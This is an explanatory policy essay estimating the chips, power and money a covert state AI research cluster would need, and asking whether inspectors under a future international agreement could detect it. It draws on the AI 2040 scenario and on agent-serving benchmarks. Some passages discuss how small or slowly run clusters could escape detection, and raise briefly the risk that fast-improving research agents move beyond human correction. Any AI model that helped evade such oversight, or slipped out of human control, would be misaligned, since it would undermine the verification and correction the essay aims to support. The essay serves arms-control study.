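# How Much Hardware Covert Automated AI Research Needs, and Whether Hidden Clusters Can Be Found

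## What a hidden AI research cluster is and how its size is measured

A hidden AI research cluster is a group of AI chips that a state failed to declare under an international agreement and secretly uses to run AI systems that do AI research. No such agreement exists as of December 2026, though researchers have drafted several. Each draft has a chance of holding if the smallest cluster that would make a difference is large enough for other states to detect, because cheating would then be risky. Otherwise, a state could sign and then cheat. It therefore helps to measure the smallest useful cluster and the smallest detectable one in the same units.

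### Research agents and the case for limiting them

The workers in such a cluster would be research agents: AI models that run in a loop with tools to plan, write code, run experiments and read the results. AI companies already use them heavily. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Two months later, OpenAI said that its agents finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own, but that they still failed 75% of the complex coding tasks involving the software for running models (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). At Anthropic, the model Claude leads 26% of the company's AI research and development work (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic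 says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). People at OpenAI still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue, so a covert effort today would probably need some human researchers as well as chips.

The worry is that agents that are good at AI research can help build better agents, which do the research even faster, and that the people in charge may lose the ability to follow or correct what is happening. Writers call a fast version of this an intelligence explosion. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* lists preventing one first among the uses of an international inspection regime. In a statement of 30 November from the Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Britain's Andy Burnham warned of a tipping point at which AI development "could involve little or no human at all". The same day, Britain's AI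 Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

OpenAI argues that automated research could also help solve alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend) and build defenses against dangerous AI, and a broad ban would give up those benefits. But OpenAI does not endorse rapid self-improvement, and says that whether to pursue it should depend on human control and informed democratic choice.

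Even if several governments wanted limits on AI development, each would need to believe that the others were keeping to them. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that without that trust, states may refuse to restrain their own development, since one-sided restraint could leave them at a strategic disadvantage. They are somewhat encouraged by arms control, where shared danger has led even rival powers to cooperate.

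### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

The United States and China are holding talks about other things. In late September they agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", due to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI in general. They also agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents (ABC News, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*).

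When Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) noted that the Chinese foreign ministry's account of the meeting describes no specific safety mechanism. The only substantive point to emerge concerned military uses of AI, not AI research. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that both leaders agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

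Burnham wants a broader "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during the UK's 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of large economies. It would be built around human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers and public benefit. The compact is only an aim so far, and none of these four headings would cap research or require anyone to declare chips. *How the UK should push for safer AI* (Krasodomski, 2026) argues that Britain can lead on such guardrails but needs the support of the US and China. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

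### Three uses for the chips

A covert effort would need computing for three jobs, which make different demands on hardware.

Running the agents uses inference compute, the computing needed to run a model after it has been trained. Each copy of a large model occupies between one and a few dozen chips. Separate copies exchange little data, so they don't have to be in the same building. The total compute can still be large. Udinmwen reported that some OpenAI researchers run up bills of as much as $23,000 a day on coding agents.

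Research agents also need experiment compute, which is the compute used for the training runs and tests that try out their ideas. For instance, they might train a small model with a changed recipe and measure whether it learns faster. One experiment might take a single chip for an hour or thousands of chips for weeks. More agents probably need more experiment compute, because faster workers test more ideas in the same time. At OpenAI, researchers who now use agents all day are running more experiments than before. An estimate that counts only the chips that run the agents will therefore be too low, perhaps by a lot.

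The last job is training a new model that uses the discoveries. It is the most concentrated of the three, because the many chips in a large training run have to exchange results constantly. Inference differs enough that some researchers hope to use the difference to enforce rules. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. Text can get in and out, so the chips can still serve a model to users, but they can't usefully join a large training run.

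Much of the writing on verification focuses on large training runs. But a state that already has a capable model could run agents and experiments for months before starting any large training run, so a verifier who watches only for those runs could miss most of the automated research. Scher and Thiergart say that agreements may in future have to focus on inference, or on the further training that developers give a model after the main run.

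Outsiders mostly cannot see how a real laboratory divides its chips among these jobs. Anthropic has proposed that AI companies report this division. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists compute allocation as one of three things the public should be able to follow, along with the share of research that AI performs and how well people oversee AI agents.

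### FLOP, FLOP per second and the H100-equivalent

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as an addition or multiplication, which neural networks perform in enormous numbers. FLOP measures an amount of work, while FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures speed. The difference matters for treaties because an agreement can set its limit in either unit. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, treat both as possible forms of a compute threshold, the quantity above which a violation becomes possible.

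The H100 is an AI chip that the American company Nvidia brought out in 2022. It performs about 10^15 operations a second on numbers stored in 16 bits, and one H100-equivalent is that much speed, whatever chip supplies it. The work a cluster gets through is then

total FLOP = number of H100-equivalents × 10^15 × utilization × seconds,

where utilization is the share of peak speed that the chips reach in practice. Take 40%, a reasonable figure for training. A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents needs about 29 days to do 10^25 operations, which is roughly half of what outside researchers estimate went into GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. A cluster of 1,000 needs nine and a half months, and one of 100 needs almost eight years. A small hidden cluster can reach any total eventually, but it may get there too late to matter.

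The H100-equivalent measures only arithmetic speed, but running a model often depends more on how fast a chip can fetch data from its memory. Nvidia's H200 does arithmetic at the same speed as the H100 and so counts as one H100-equivalent, yet it has about 40% more memory bandwidth and will often run agents faster. This difference matters in practice because the H200 is the most advanced chip that China can buy under US licenses, as AsiaOne reported Bessent saying. The unit works well for experiments and training but is a rougher measure for agents.

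### From chips to power, money and buildings

Estimates of the power needed to run one H100 usually range from 1 to 1.3 kilowatts. The chip itself draws up to 700 watts. It sits in a server with ordinary processors, network cards and fans, and Nvidia rates its standard eight-chip server, the DGX H100, at a maximum of 10.2 kilowatts, or just under 1.3 per chip. Cooling the building and converting the power add more, but real workloads seldom hold a server at its maximum, so these two effects partly cancel. Some authors then round down to 1 kilowatt, as Koopmanschap and Barten do when they put 10,000 H100-equivalents at 10 megawatts. An estimate of 130 megawatts for 100,000 H100s uses the server's rated maximum instead. The difference matters little here because the cluster sizes being compared differ by factors of ten. An average American home uses about 1.2 kilowatts around the clock, roughly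 as much as one chip.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Chips alone, at $30,000 each | A familiar building of that size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100–130 kW | $3 million | A 12-metre shipping container |
| 1,000 | 1–1.3 MW | $30 million | A supermarket or hotel, going by the cooling equipment outside |
| 10,000 | 10–13 MW | $300 million | A small warehouse of about 2,000 square metres, with far more cooling plant than a warehouse needs |
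| 100,000 | 100–130 MW | $3 billion | A large distribution warehouse of about 20,000 square metres |

The container, the cooling comparison and the 2,000 square metres are from Koopmanschap and Barten. The floor area in the bottom row is theirs multiplied by ten. The price per H100 is an assumed round number within the range of about $25,000 to $40,000 that buyers commonly paid when the chips were new, and it leaves out servers, networking and the building. Even so, a university department could afford a hundred chips, and the cost column suggests that a major state could afford any cluster in the table.

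A cluster built from newer hardware needs fewer chips and less power. Nvidia's later eight-chip server, the DGX B200, provides about 18 H100-equivalents at a rated 14.3 kilowatts, or 0.8 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents built from these servers would need fewer than 4,500 chips and about 8 megawatts. The power column is therefore closer to an upper limit than a forecast, and detection methods that rely on electricity or heat become somewhat less effective with each generation of chips.

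### Three parts of enforcement

Koopmanschap and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory start from the principle that any group of chips large enough to break an agreement must be under some form of control. They divide enforcement into three parts.

One task in verification is keeping monitored chips compliant. These chips are in declared data centers, where inspectors can visit, use cameras, and measure power use and network traffic to check what the operator says the chips are doing. If they still have doubts, they can have the chips switched off.

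Another approach is to track each new chip from the factory through testing and packaging, to ensure that it ends up in a monitored building. This is easier because a handful of companies control the key steps in making advanced AI chips.

The last is finding hidden chips, which already existed when the agreement began but were never declared by their owner. Baker and colleagues propose much the same scheme, in which a verifier would confirm that declared uses of computing comply with the rules, that all activity at known data centers is accounted for, and that nobody has a hidden data center or a large scattered collection of chips. Their analysis covers thousands of chips running for several months, so it does not cover the top row of the table, and the 1,000 row is at the edge of its range.

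Tracking chips can narrow the search for hidden clusters a good deal. If no new chip escapes tracking, the hidden stock can't grow, and inspectors need to search only for hardware that existed on the day the agreement took effect. Good records also limit how large a hidden cluster could be, because nobody can build one out of chips that inspectors have already counted elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart would rely mainly on tracking chips because, they argue, the supply chain is narrow and easy to watch, while secret data centers may be hard to spot and several small ones can increasingly work together as one large one.

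Even with tracking, hidden chips would still have to be searched for, because companies have sold AI chips for years without any international register, and a new register will not show where those chips went. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden chips is the first part of enforcement to fail as clusters shrink, and that existing proposals focus mostly on monitored sites. Their confidence in the other two parts, monitoring and tracking, assumes that states carry them out properly. If tracking misses chips made after the agreement, those chips can end up in hidden clusters too. Koopmanschap and Barten also leave consumer graphics cards out of the count and do not examine how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement.

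## What size of hidden effort would matter strategically

How large a hidden cluster must be to matter depends on what the other parties to the agreement fear, and two reasonable tests can give opposite answers for the same cluster.

### An absolute test and a relative test

Under the absolute test, a hidden effort is significant if it could reach a specified dangerous capability within a specified period. The capability might be AI that does all of a laboratory's research without human help, or superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best people at nearly every intellectual task. The period should be roughly as long as the effort is likely to stay hidden, plus the time other states would need to respond.

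The relative test compares the hidden effort with the declared frontier, the most capable AI that the parties develop openly. An effort is significant if it could overtake that frontier or wipe out another state's lead. Leads are currently short. According to *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026), Chinese models may fall as much as nine months behind their competitors, so an effort that gained nine months could change who leads.

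A government that doubts anyone can control a superintelligence should care most about the absolute test, because an uncontrolled system is dangerous even if the state that built it was behind its rival. If a government mainly fears a rival's power, it should care more about the relative test.

Suppose a state has a hidden cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents and starts level with the declared frontier. During a full pause the frontier does not advance, so the state takes the lead with its first real improvement. The cluster passes the relative test early, though it might need decades to build anything dangerous. If declared companies are advancing quickly instead, the same cluster falls further behind every month and fails the relative test. But it may reach the dangerous capability sooner than it would have during the pause, because the state can copy what those companies publish. Whether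 that matters depends on how well the leaders can use their more capable AI to defend against it.

### The nuclear precedent

Nuclear inspectors already use a number of this kind. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount of nuclear material that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (uranium that is at least 20% uranium-235). These amounts allow for material lost during manufacture, so they are larger than what ends up in a bomb. The Nagasaki bomb, for example, contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium.

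The agency pairs the amounts with deadlines based on how long a state would need to turn the material into a weapon. It aims to detect a diversion of fresh plutonium or highly enriched uranium within about a month, and a diversion of low-enriched uranium, which needs much more processing, within about a year. The absolute test therefore sets both an amount and a time, and a compute agreement could do the same.

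But a fixed number is hard to defend for chips because, unlike plutonium, they can be reused. Plutonium that goes into one bomb can't go into another, and 8 kilograms in a vault are still 8 kilograms ten years later. A cluster's work adds up, so one that seems harmless after six months may not be after six years. An agreement would have to count something like chip-years (one chip running for one year), which inspectors can't weigh as they can plutonium.

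The amount of computing needed for a given capability also falls as researchers find better algorithms. If it halved every year, a limit of 100,000 chips would have to drop to about 100 after ten years to give the same protection. In 1995 Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, made a milder version of this complaint about the nuclear figures. They argued that skilled designers could build a bomb with far less material and that the IAEA should cut its figures about eightfold, but the IAEA has kept them. A bomb still needs a critical mass, though, while AI has no known physical minimum anywhere near the size of today's clusters.

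A commenter in the online discussion of AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* partly defends the nuclear comparison, arguing that although ideas leak, chips are physical objects that governments can verify, as they do fissile material. The commenter adds that this works only while advanced AI needs enormous amounts of computing, and that an agreement's members should mainly watch whether it still does.

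### The covert project in *AI 2040*

*AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), a long scenario from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, includes numerical estimates for a covert effort. In the scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. The group calls this Plan A and recommends it, but does not predict that it will happen. One branch of the scenario follows a secret Chinese project, and the estimates are in a supplement titled "Covert AI Projects".

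The supplement assumes that the United States carries out its side competently and that China, also competently, starts diverting chips one year before the deal. Under those conditions, the group estimates that China could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing (an 80% interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. A reader quotes this estimate under *Additional research for Plan A*, Thomas Larsen's follow-up post. The same reader gives the median as 1.5 million H100-equivalents, which, according to the reply, doesn't account for detection.

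For the branch itself, the AI Futures Project assumes a smaller covert project of about 500,000 H100-equivalents. The world has about 200 million at the start of 2029, and about half of them are used for AI research and development. The covert project therefore has 0.25% of the world's AI computing power, or 1/200 as much as the open research effort.

That is still a huge cluster. At the power and prices assumed earlier for H100s, it would draw 500 to 650 megawatts and its chips alone would cost $15 billion, though hardware from 2029 should be more efficient. According to the *Compute Forecast* for AI 2027, the same group's previous scenario, a leading AI company had about this much computing power in early 2025. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought a similar quantity of advanced chips, over 450,000, into China in 2024 and 2025. However, they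 were evading export controls, and most of the chips didn't have to stay hidden once they arrived.

The covert project in the branch is slow. One reader worked out that it would match top human experts across the board in about 2043 and reach superintelligence in about 2044. The reader was baffled that the last year of work would take more than ten years, since the scenario's restrictions take full effect in early 2030, only about a year before an unrestricted race would have produced superintelligence.

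The author who replied did not dispute the dates. They explained that compute is a key driver of progress and the covert project has very little of it. They also said that Plan A is meant to limit how many new algorithms reach the project, by having declared companies improve their AI mostly with more chips rather than better methods.

### How the pace depends on the number of chips

A simple rule helps to see how much rests on these assumptions. Suppose that the speed of research grows with the number of chips raised to some power *a*. Then

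years needed = years of racing left × (racing chips ÷ hidden chips)^*a*,

where "years of racing left" is how long the frontier would have taken to reach the dangerous capability with no agreement. If *a* is 1, a project with 200 times fewer chips goes 200 times slower. If *a* is 0, chips make no difference at all. The branch's dates fit an *a* of about 0.5, because the square root of 200 is 14 and the project takes 14 years, from 2030 to 2044, to do one year's work. The AI Futures Project uses a more elaborate model, so this is only a rough check on its answer.

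The table applies the rule to clusters of different sizes, with one year of racing left and 100 million H100-equivalents in the race.

| Hidden H100-equivalents | Years needed if *a* = 0.3 | Years needed if *a* = 0.5 | Years needed if *a* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 16 | 100 | 630 |
| 100,000 | 8 | 32 | 126 |
| 500,000 | 5 | 14 | 41 |
| 1,500,000 | 3.5 | 8 | 19 |

Researchers disagree about *a*, largely because they disagree about how much the agents' progress depends on experiment compute. For small clusters, this disagreement matters far more than anything else. A cluster of 10,000 could be a serious long-term worry or no worry at all, and the scenario doesn't show which.

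For large clusters, the exact number of chips matters a great deal. With 500,000 chips, the covert project fails the relative test because the declared companies reach superintelligence in 2040, four years before it does. With the supplement's median of 1.5 million chips and the same *a* of 0.5, the project would need only about eight years and would finish in 2038, two years before them. One million chips would be enough for a tie. The branch's reassuring outcome therefore seems to depend on giving the covert project a third of the chips in the group's median estimate. In the group's defense, a bigger project is probably easier to find, and the author who replied thought that even a 500,000-chip project would very likely be detected.

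The comparison with 100 million chips may also overstate the open race's research effort. Those chips belong to several companies that partly repeat each other's work, and AI 2027 expects each of the largest two or three to control only 15% to 20% of the world's AI computing by the end of 2027. The covert project has 30 to 40 times fewer chips than one such company uses for research, compared with 200 times fewer than all the companies together. The branch's dates would then imply an *a* of roughly 0.75, and tripling the number of hidden chips would speed the project up even more.

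If *a* is below 1, the same total compute also produces more progress when fewer chips run for longer. With an *a* of 0.5, 100,000 chips running for five years get more than twice as far as 500,000 chips running for one year, although both use 500,000 chip-years. This is another reason a significant quantity of compute is hard to define, because two efforts that use the same total can pose very different threats, and the smaller, slower one may be harder to detect.

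### The same project during a full shutdown

Plan A lets declared AI continue to improve. Plan S, sketched as an alternative, would have states shut down frontier development, and some critics prefer it. One commenter proposed going further and destroying chip factories, chipmaking machines and a large share of existing chips.

One of the authors replied that giving up advanced chips might be as good as Plan A or better, but would make covert projects more important. A project with 100,000 chips gains little geopolitical advantage under Plan A. In a world without advanced chips, by 2040 the same project might have made its algorithms 10 to 100 times better and be a few years from fully automating AI research, and it might reach superintelligence a few years after that. That timeline is somewhat faster than the 32 years in the table and closer to an *a* of 0.4. The author offered this scenario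 as a possibility and said the group's models didn't make the answer obvious either way.

The commenter was not persuaded, for three reasons. One was that they believed most AI chips break after about five years of use, which would cripple a project that couldn't replace them. This objection is serious for any effort meant to last more than a decade. If half of the branch's 500,000 chips failed every five years with no replacements, the rule above with an *a* of 0.5 gives a project length of more than fifty years instead of fourteen. A state running a covert project would therefore need a large stock of spares, chips that last much longer than the commenter thinks, or a continuing secret supply, which would depend on gaps in tracking new chips.

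They next argued that spies would probably uncover the project and that other states would then bomb it. They put the chance of discovery at over 70% but didn't show how they got that figure.

The commenter also questioned whether a smarter AI would be enough to win. Unless the AI could build decisive weapons in a basement, a covert state would have to turn its advantage into factories, robots and drones, which would stand out in a world with few computers. Under Plan A, however, the world is full of AI data centers and robots. A state with a secretly superior AI might seize a few percent of the data centers and put its AI in charge of the existing industrial base.

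That last argument weakens the case that a small project matters only during a shutdown. A shutdown makes it easier to get ahead, but may make it harder to use the lead before others respond. Which effect is larger depends mostly on how much a superintelligence could do with little hardware and few machines, and nobody has good evidence on that.

Another reader worried about what Plan A does to the relative test. If dozens of companies catch up with the frontier and the deal then collapses, dozens of laboratories could be able to build superintelligence. The reply was that by 2040 in the scenario, lie detectors and better ways of verifying AI use make everyone very confident that no covert project exists. The author conceded that this is only true if states can detect covert projects after they have started, and not just while they are diverting their chips. The reply also doesn't help much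 if the deal collapses in its early years, before those tools are ready.

### Starting with stolen weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model on suitable chips. Plan A makes research public but keeps weights secret. A state that stole the weights could run agents and experiments without first doing the large training run, which is the most concentrated and conspicuous of the three uses for chips.

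For a slow project, even a small head start saves many years. Suppose a state with 500,000 hidden chips is nine months behind the frontier when an agreement takes effect. At one-fourteenth of racing speed, it would take more than ten years to close that gap, so it would need about 25 years to reach superintelligence, compared with 14 if it had started at the frontier. Stealing the leader's weights just before the deal could avoid most of that delay, but not necessarily all, since the leader also knows things about training that aren't in the weights.

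Stealing weights later could be worse. In the scenario, declared AI reaches roughly the level of top human experts and pauses there from about 2035 to 2040. The covert project would not reach that level by itself until 2043, but by the reader's dates it would then need only about one more year to reach superintelligence. If it stole a declared model in 2035, it might finish in 2036, eight years sooner than it would alone and four years before the declared companies. It would pass both tests with no more chips than before.

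This probably overstates how fast the covert project would move. Under Plan A the declared companies make progress mainly by using more compute, so their best models could be large and take a lot of compute to run. A project with 0.25% of the world's chips could run far fewer copies than the companies do, and might need time to reduce the compute each copy uses. But even if that took three years, the covert project would still finish first.

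So how many hidden chips are too many depends heavily on how well companies protect their models. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that developers can't add security at the end, because the necessary infrastructure takes years to build, and that AI laboratories are unable to adopt the right security culture for cultural and economic reasons. A state can also get part of the benefit without stealing anything, by training its own model on the outputs of a better one, which is called distillation. Ahmed lists a crackdown on distillation among the current pressures on Chinese laboratories.

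### Receiving leaked algorithms

Algorithms are harder to protect than weights, because a researcher can carry the main idea in their head. Plan A doesn't try to protect most of them. It calls for companies to publish their methods, partly so that inspectors and outside researchers can see what they are doing, and partly because companies have less reason to pay for a discovery they can't keep to themselves. Plan A accepts that the covert project will learn whatever is published. According to a reply under *Additional research for Plan A*, algorithms spread to covert projects but compute doesn't, so Plan A increases the number of declared chips while holding algorithmic progress back.

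Leaked algorithms affect the two tests differently. If published work supplies half of the discoveries the covert project still needs, the project takes 7 years instead of 14, and the absolute test becomes much easier to pass. The relative test may hardly change, since the declared companies have the same algorithms and 200 times as many chips. It does change if the agreement forbids declared companies to use a method that the covert project can still try. A commenter asked what would stop a secret project from recreating algorithms that everyone else had agreed to avoid, and nothing in Plan A's treatment of compute would prevent this.

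The same commenter estimated that the human brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, the speed of one H100-equivalent. Estimates for the brain vary by a factor of a hundred or more in each direction, but by this one the project's 500,000 chips would match half a million brains. If that is even roughly right, the covert project already has enough hardware for something very dangerous, and is slow only because it doesn't know how to use it. The comparison doesn't show how long it would take to find that knowledge, but it does suggest that the required number of chips could fall a lot.

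Plan A's critics doubt that governments can slow the flow of new algorithms enough. One commenter imagined a small, overworked American regulator dealing with a subtle improvement in an Indian model, and concluded that such oversight would slow algorithmic progress by no more than a factor of two. Another argued that publishing everything wouldn't discourage research much, since whoever makes a discovery still gets to use it first. Romeo Dean, a co-author of the scenario, accepted much the same point on a podcast and said that most of the slowdown would have to come from regulation, according to a commenter who helps make the podcast. If regulation fails, the branch shows the covert project progressing too slowly, because the project would receive far more help from outside than Plan A assumes.

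Another commenter claimed that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale, meaning that the new methods mainly help those with a lot of compute. If so, a hidden project with a small cluster would gain less from reading the papers than the declared companies do.

The worst case is an algorithm so efficient that it makes AI superhuman on modest hardware. One commenter thought researchers would probably find and publish such an algorithm, so he or she wanted governments to restrict the sharing of AI research and place Chinese officials in American laboratories and American officials in Chinese ones. A reply pointed out that both governments would then know the algorithm, and either could secretly run many superintelligences. No limit on cluster size would prevent this. One of the scenario's authors was open to stricter research controls if they had political support, but worried that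 such controls would make it harder for the public to judge AI risks.

### Why a late agreement has to catch smaller clusters

Covert projects become much more worrying if the deal starts after AI can do all of a company's coding, according to a reply under *Additional research for Plan A*. The deal in the scenario begins a year before that point, and the commenter says a significantly earlier start would be better still. Larsen writes in the post that team members had different intuitions about covert projects while working on the scenario and that substantial uncertainty remains.

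Under the rule above, the later an agreement takes effect, the smaller the hidden clusters inspectors would have to find. If only three months of racing are left when it takes effect, and *a* is 0.5, then 500,000 hidden chips need three and a half years to complete the remaining work and 100,000 need eight. With a full year of racing left, a hidden project would need 16 times as many chips to finish in the same time.

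## The hardware needed to run a population of AI research agents

Running the agents is the easiest part of a covert effort's footprint to estimate, because companies sell the same service to the public and outsiders can test the hardware. A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words, averaging about three-quarters of an English word. The number of chips that a group of agents needs is

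chips = agents × tokens per second per agent ÷ tokens per second per chip.

If 10,000 agents each generate 50 tokens a second, and each chip can generate 1,000 tokens a second across all the agents it runs, the agents need 500 chips. If these are H100s, they draw 500 to 650 kilowatts and cost about $15 million, so the facility would be small and affordable.

### What limits a chip's output

A model's weights are numbers called parameters, and many large models use only a fraction of them, the active parameters, for any one token. Writing a token takes about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for each active parameter. A model with 1 trillion parameters, 50 billion of them active, therefore needs about 100 billion operations per token. At its peak of 10^15 operations a second, an H100 could write about 10,000 tokens a second with this model.

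In practice, an H100 writes far fewer tokens because it also has to fetch the model's parameters from memory. At one byte each, the active parameters take up 50 gigabytes, and an H100 reads about 3,350 gigabytes a second. If it served only one agent at a time, it would have to read all 50 gigabytes for each token. It could then write only about 67 tokens a second, and its arithmetic circuits would be idle more than 99% of the time.

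Operators get around this by batching, where the chip fetches each parameter once and uses it for many agents' next tokens. Bigger batches produce more tokens in total but make each agent wait longer for its own. This trade-off is central to *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and hardware. AA-AgentPerf measures how many agents a system can run at once, using recorded sessions in which agents fixed problems in real software. Because of the trade-off, the two speeds in the formula aren't independent, and a state that wants its agents to write twice as fast will probably need more than twice as many chips.

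Agents are also harder to serve than ordinary chatbots because they work from so much text. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf* test, the average request has about 27,000 tokens of input, while the median reply is about 150 tokens. Reading 27,000 tokens from scratch at every step would take an H100 at least 2.7 seconds with the example model. To avoid this, operators store the results of the model's attention mechanism, which relates each token to the ones before it, so that the chip processes only new tokens.

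The stored data takes up memory, though. If each token needs 50 kilobytes, an agent working from 100,000 tokens needs 5 gigabytes for itself. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, notes that long conversations strain a chip's fast memory and force operators to move some of the stored data to slower memory or disks.

Agents spend part of their time waiting for tools, such as a program that tests their code. Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf Methodology* lists delays in the benchmark from under 0.1 seconds to 5 seconds, with a median of about 1 second. A research agent may wait hours for an experiment, and its chip can run other agents in the meantime. If each of the 10,000 agents spent half its time waiting, 250 chips would be enough.

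### How far the estimate can move

The table changes one input at a time by a factor of ten and gives the number of chips needed.

| Input, with its starting value | Ten times lower | Starting value | Ten times higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents (10,000) | 50 | 500 | 5,000 |
| Tokens per second per agent (50) | 50 | 500 | 5,000 |
| Tokens per second per chip (1,000) | 5,000 | 500 | 50 |

The agents would need half a chip if all three inputs moved in the helpful direction at once, and 500,000 chips if all three moved in the other direction. Neither extreme is realistic. The state chooses the number of agents, so only the two speeds are uncertain. If each speed could be wrong by a factor of ten and the errors were independent, they would often partly cancel, and a reasonable range would be about 20 to 13,000 chips. Most of that range is below the 10,000-chip row of the earlier table of cluster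 sizes.

### A worked example with 2026 hardware

For DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, we can use test results instead of guesses. NVIDIA reports that at 30 tokens a second per agent, one of its GB300 chips can run 57.5 agents at once and one H200 can run 1.4. Running 10,000 agents at that speed would therefore take about 174 GB300s or 7,100 H200s.

The published power figures, 61,400 agents per megawatt on the GB300 and 2,600 on the H200, cover only the chip and its memory. Processors, networking and cooling roughly double the power draw, so the GB300s would need about 350 kilowatts and the H200s 7 to 9 megawatts.

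A GB300 does arithmetic about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, so 174 of them count as 435 H100-equivalents, close to the 500 in the first example. The H200s count as 7,100. Running the same agents therefore takes 16 times as many H100-equivalents on the older chips, so to estimate how many agents a hidden cluster could run, inspectors need to know which chips it contains as well as its total in H100-equivalents.

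Memory probably explains much of the gap. An eight-chip H200 server has 1,128 gigabytes of fast memory. The example model's weights fill 1,000 of them, leaving room for the stored data of about 25 agents, or three per chip. A GB300 system links 72 chips that together have more than 20,000 gigabytes, so after storing one copy of the weights it still has room for over 50 agents per chip. The sizes in this example are assumed, so the close match with the measured 57.5 is partly luck.

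The H200 result is probably too pessimistic. NVIDIA tuned the GB300 system itself, while Artificial Analysis set up the H200s and cautions that their setup may have more room for improvement. A covert project with only H200s would have a strong reason to improve it, for instance by linking several servers to share one copy of the weights.

### Larger models need many more chips

The world's best models take more computing to run than DeepSeek V4 Pro. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, estimates how many agents the world's chips could support with each kind of model. Li and Bye started from projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, which limits how many AI chips factories can make. They converted shipments from 2025 through 2027 into GB300-equivalents and multiplied by the number of agents each could run.

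With DeepSeek V4 Pro, an estimated 1.9 billion agents could run at once. With today's most capable models, the agents would work as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. An agent that never stops works 168 hours a week, or 4.2 full-time jobs, so this is 33 million to 167 million agents. The same hardware therefore supports 11 to 57 times fewer agents with the top models than with DeepSeek. Dividing the measured 57.5 agents per GB300 by that ratio gives between one and five agents per GB300 for the top models.

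The next table uses these figures for the cluster sizes compared earlier, assuming that every chip runs agents.

| H100-equivalents | Top-model agents on GB300s | DeepSeek V4 Pro agents on GB300s | DeepSeek V4 Pro agents on H200s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40–200 | 2,300 | 140 |
| 1,000 | 400–2,000 | 23,000 | 1,400 |
| 10,000 | 4,000–20,000 | 230,000 | 14,000 |
| 100,000 | 40,000–200,000 | 2.3 million | 140,000 |

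Ten thousand agents running a top model need 5,000 to 25,000 H100-equivalents, 10 to 50 times as many as in the first example. Recent servers draw 0.8 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, so this hardware would draw 4 to 20 megawatts. A state could avoid most of that hardware and power use by running a model that needs less compute, but its agents would be worse at research, perhaps much worse at the parts that need judgment.

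The covert project in *AI 2040* has 500,000 H100-equivalents and could run between 200,000 and 1 million top-model agents if it used its chips for nothing else. With that many agents, most of the project's slowness must come from something other than a shortage of them.

### A check from what OpenAI spends

OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October at list prices, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026). That is $100 an hour, enough to rent 40 H100s all day at $2.50 an hour each, an assumed but ordinary price. A covert project with 1,000 researchers who used agents as heavily would need 40,000 H100s.

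This is an upper bound, because models are priced above the cost of the chips that run them. Li and Bye's figures allow a rough estimate of the difference. They calculate that a fifth of the projected hardware, serving paying customers at current prices, would bring in $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year. If they used the 57.5 figure for DeepSeek, the projected hardware is about 33 million GB300-equivalents, and each one serving customers would bring in $45 to $92 an hour. At those rates, the median researcher's $100 an hour pays for one or two GB300s, or roughly three to six H100-equivalents instead of 40. The thousand researchers would then need 3,000 to 6,000 H100-equivalents.

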